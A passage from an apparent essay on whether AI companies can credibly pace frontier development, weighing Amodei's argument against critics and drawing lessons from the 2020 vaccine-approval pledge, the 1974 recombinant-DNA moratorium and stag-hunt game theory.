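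Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that Anthropic might go through six more generations of models between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add at most 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days.

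Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that restraint can be less of a disadvantage than it seems. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. If skilled staff and customers leave careless firms, t falls. Thezvi replies that candidates may praise a practice because they want the job, and that a company that races in order to lead by example also pushes others to race.

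The same essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of Amodei's reasons is that authoritarian states might build AI first, which is a worry about stopping while others continue. His other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that he thinks companies can build it safely, would apply even if everyone stopped. Thezvi asks him to say plainly whether he would want a pause that included all relevant parties, and presumes that he would not. If that is right, Amodei prefers a slower race to both a fast race and no race, and a model with only racing and stopping as options leaves out his preferred outcome.

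### Vaccine makers in 2020

On 8 September 2020, nine companies developing COVID-19 vaccines published a joint pledge to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after a phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing, had demonstrated safety and efficacy. The companies were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. President Trump had suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the presidential election on 3 November, and many people feared that political pressure would rush approval.

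The companies kept the pledge in the United States. In October, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for a median of at least two months' follow-up after the last dose. Pfizer and BioNTech announced their first phase 3 results on 9 November and applied for authorisation on 20 November, and Moderna applied ten days later. The FDA authorised both vaccines in December. Russia, which was not part of the pledge, had registered its Sputnik V vaccine in August before starting a phase 3 trial.

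The FDA probably did more than the pledge to make restraint credible. A company that applied too early would have gained little if the agency refused, so caution may have been the best choice whatever the other eight companies did. An application would also have been visible, and Pfizer and Moderna had published their trial plans in September. The pledge would have mattered most if political pressure had weakened the FDA, because each company would then have had to worry about a rival winning early authorisation. Since the agency kept to its standard, the outcome cannot show whether the companies would have kept the pledge under those conditions.

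### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules". New techniques let biologists join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Berg and his colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks better. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself.

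By most accounts, laboratories observed the moratorium. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the danger, but still ruled out some experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines in 1976.

Few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of the researchers knew one another. A scientist who broke the moratorium could get credit for the result only by publishing it, which would reveal the breach. The request covered only certain experiments, and the planned conference gave scientists a date when they could expect a decision. There was also little money to be made at that stage.

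Researchers were less reliable in showing restraint once they were competing for a valuable result. In 1977, *Science* reported that a University of California, San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene had used a carrier molecule before the NIH certified it. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. This time there were formal rules and a funder that could enforce them, but the team also had more to gain from speed.

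AI development shares one of these conditions, because only a few companies work at the frontier. But what those companies do is much harder to see. A company can benefit from using a new model internally for months without publishing anything, whereas a vaccine maker earns nothing before approval. Amodei's proposed law would provide part of what is missing by letting an authority block the training or internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release.

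### One outcome from each race

The pledges of 1974 and 2020 are also well known partly because people kept them, so they may make voluntary restraint look more reliable than it is. Nobody can test what would have happened in the autumn of 2020 without the FDA, or in 2026 if Amodei had faced a rival he trusted.

In all these cases, outsiders cannot directly observe the firms' payoffs and beliefs. A developer that keeps racing may be in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a stag hunt with too little confidence that its rivals will cooperate, and it may make the same public statements in either case.

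A single history would be hard to interpret even if the payoffs were known, because laboratory groups that played the same stag hunt ended up making efficient choices at very different rates.
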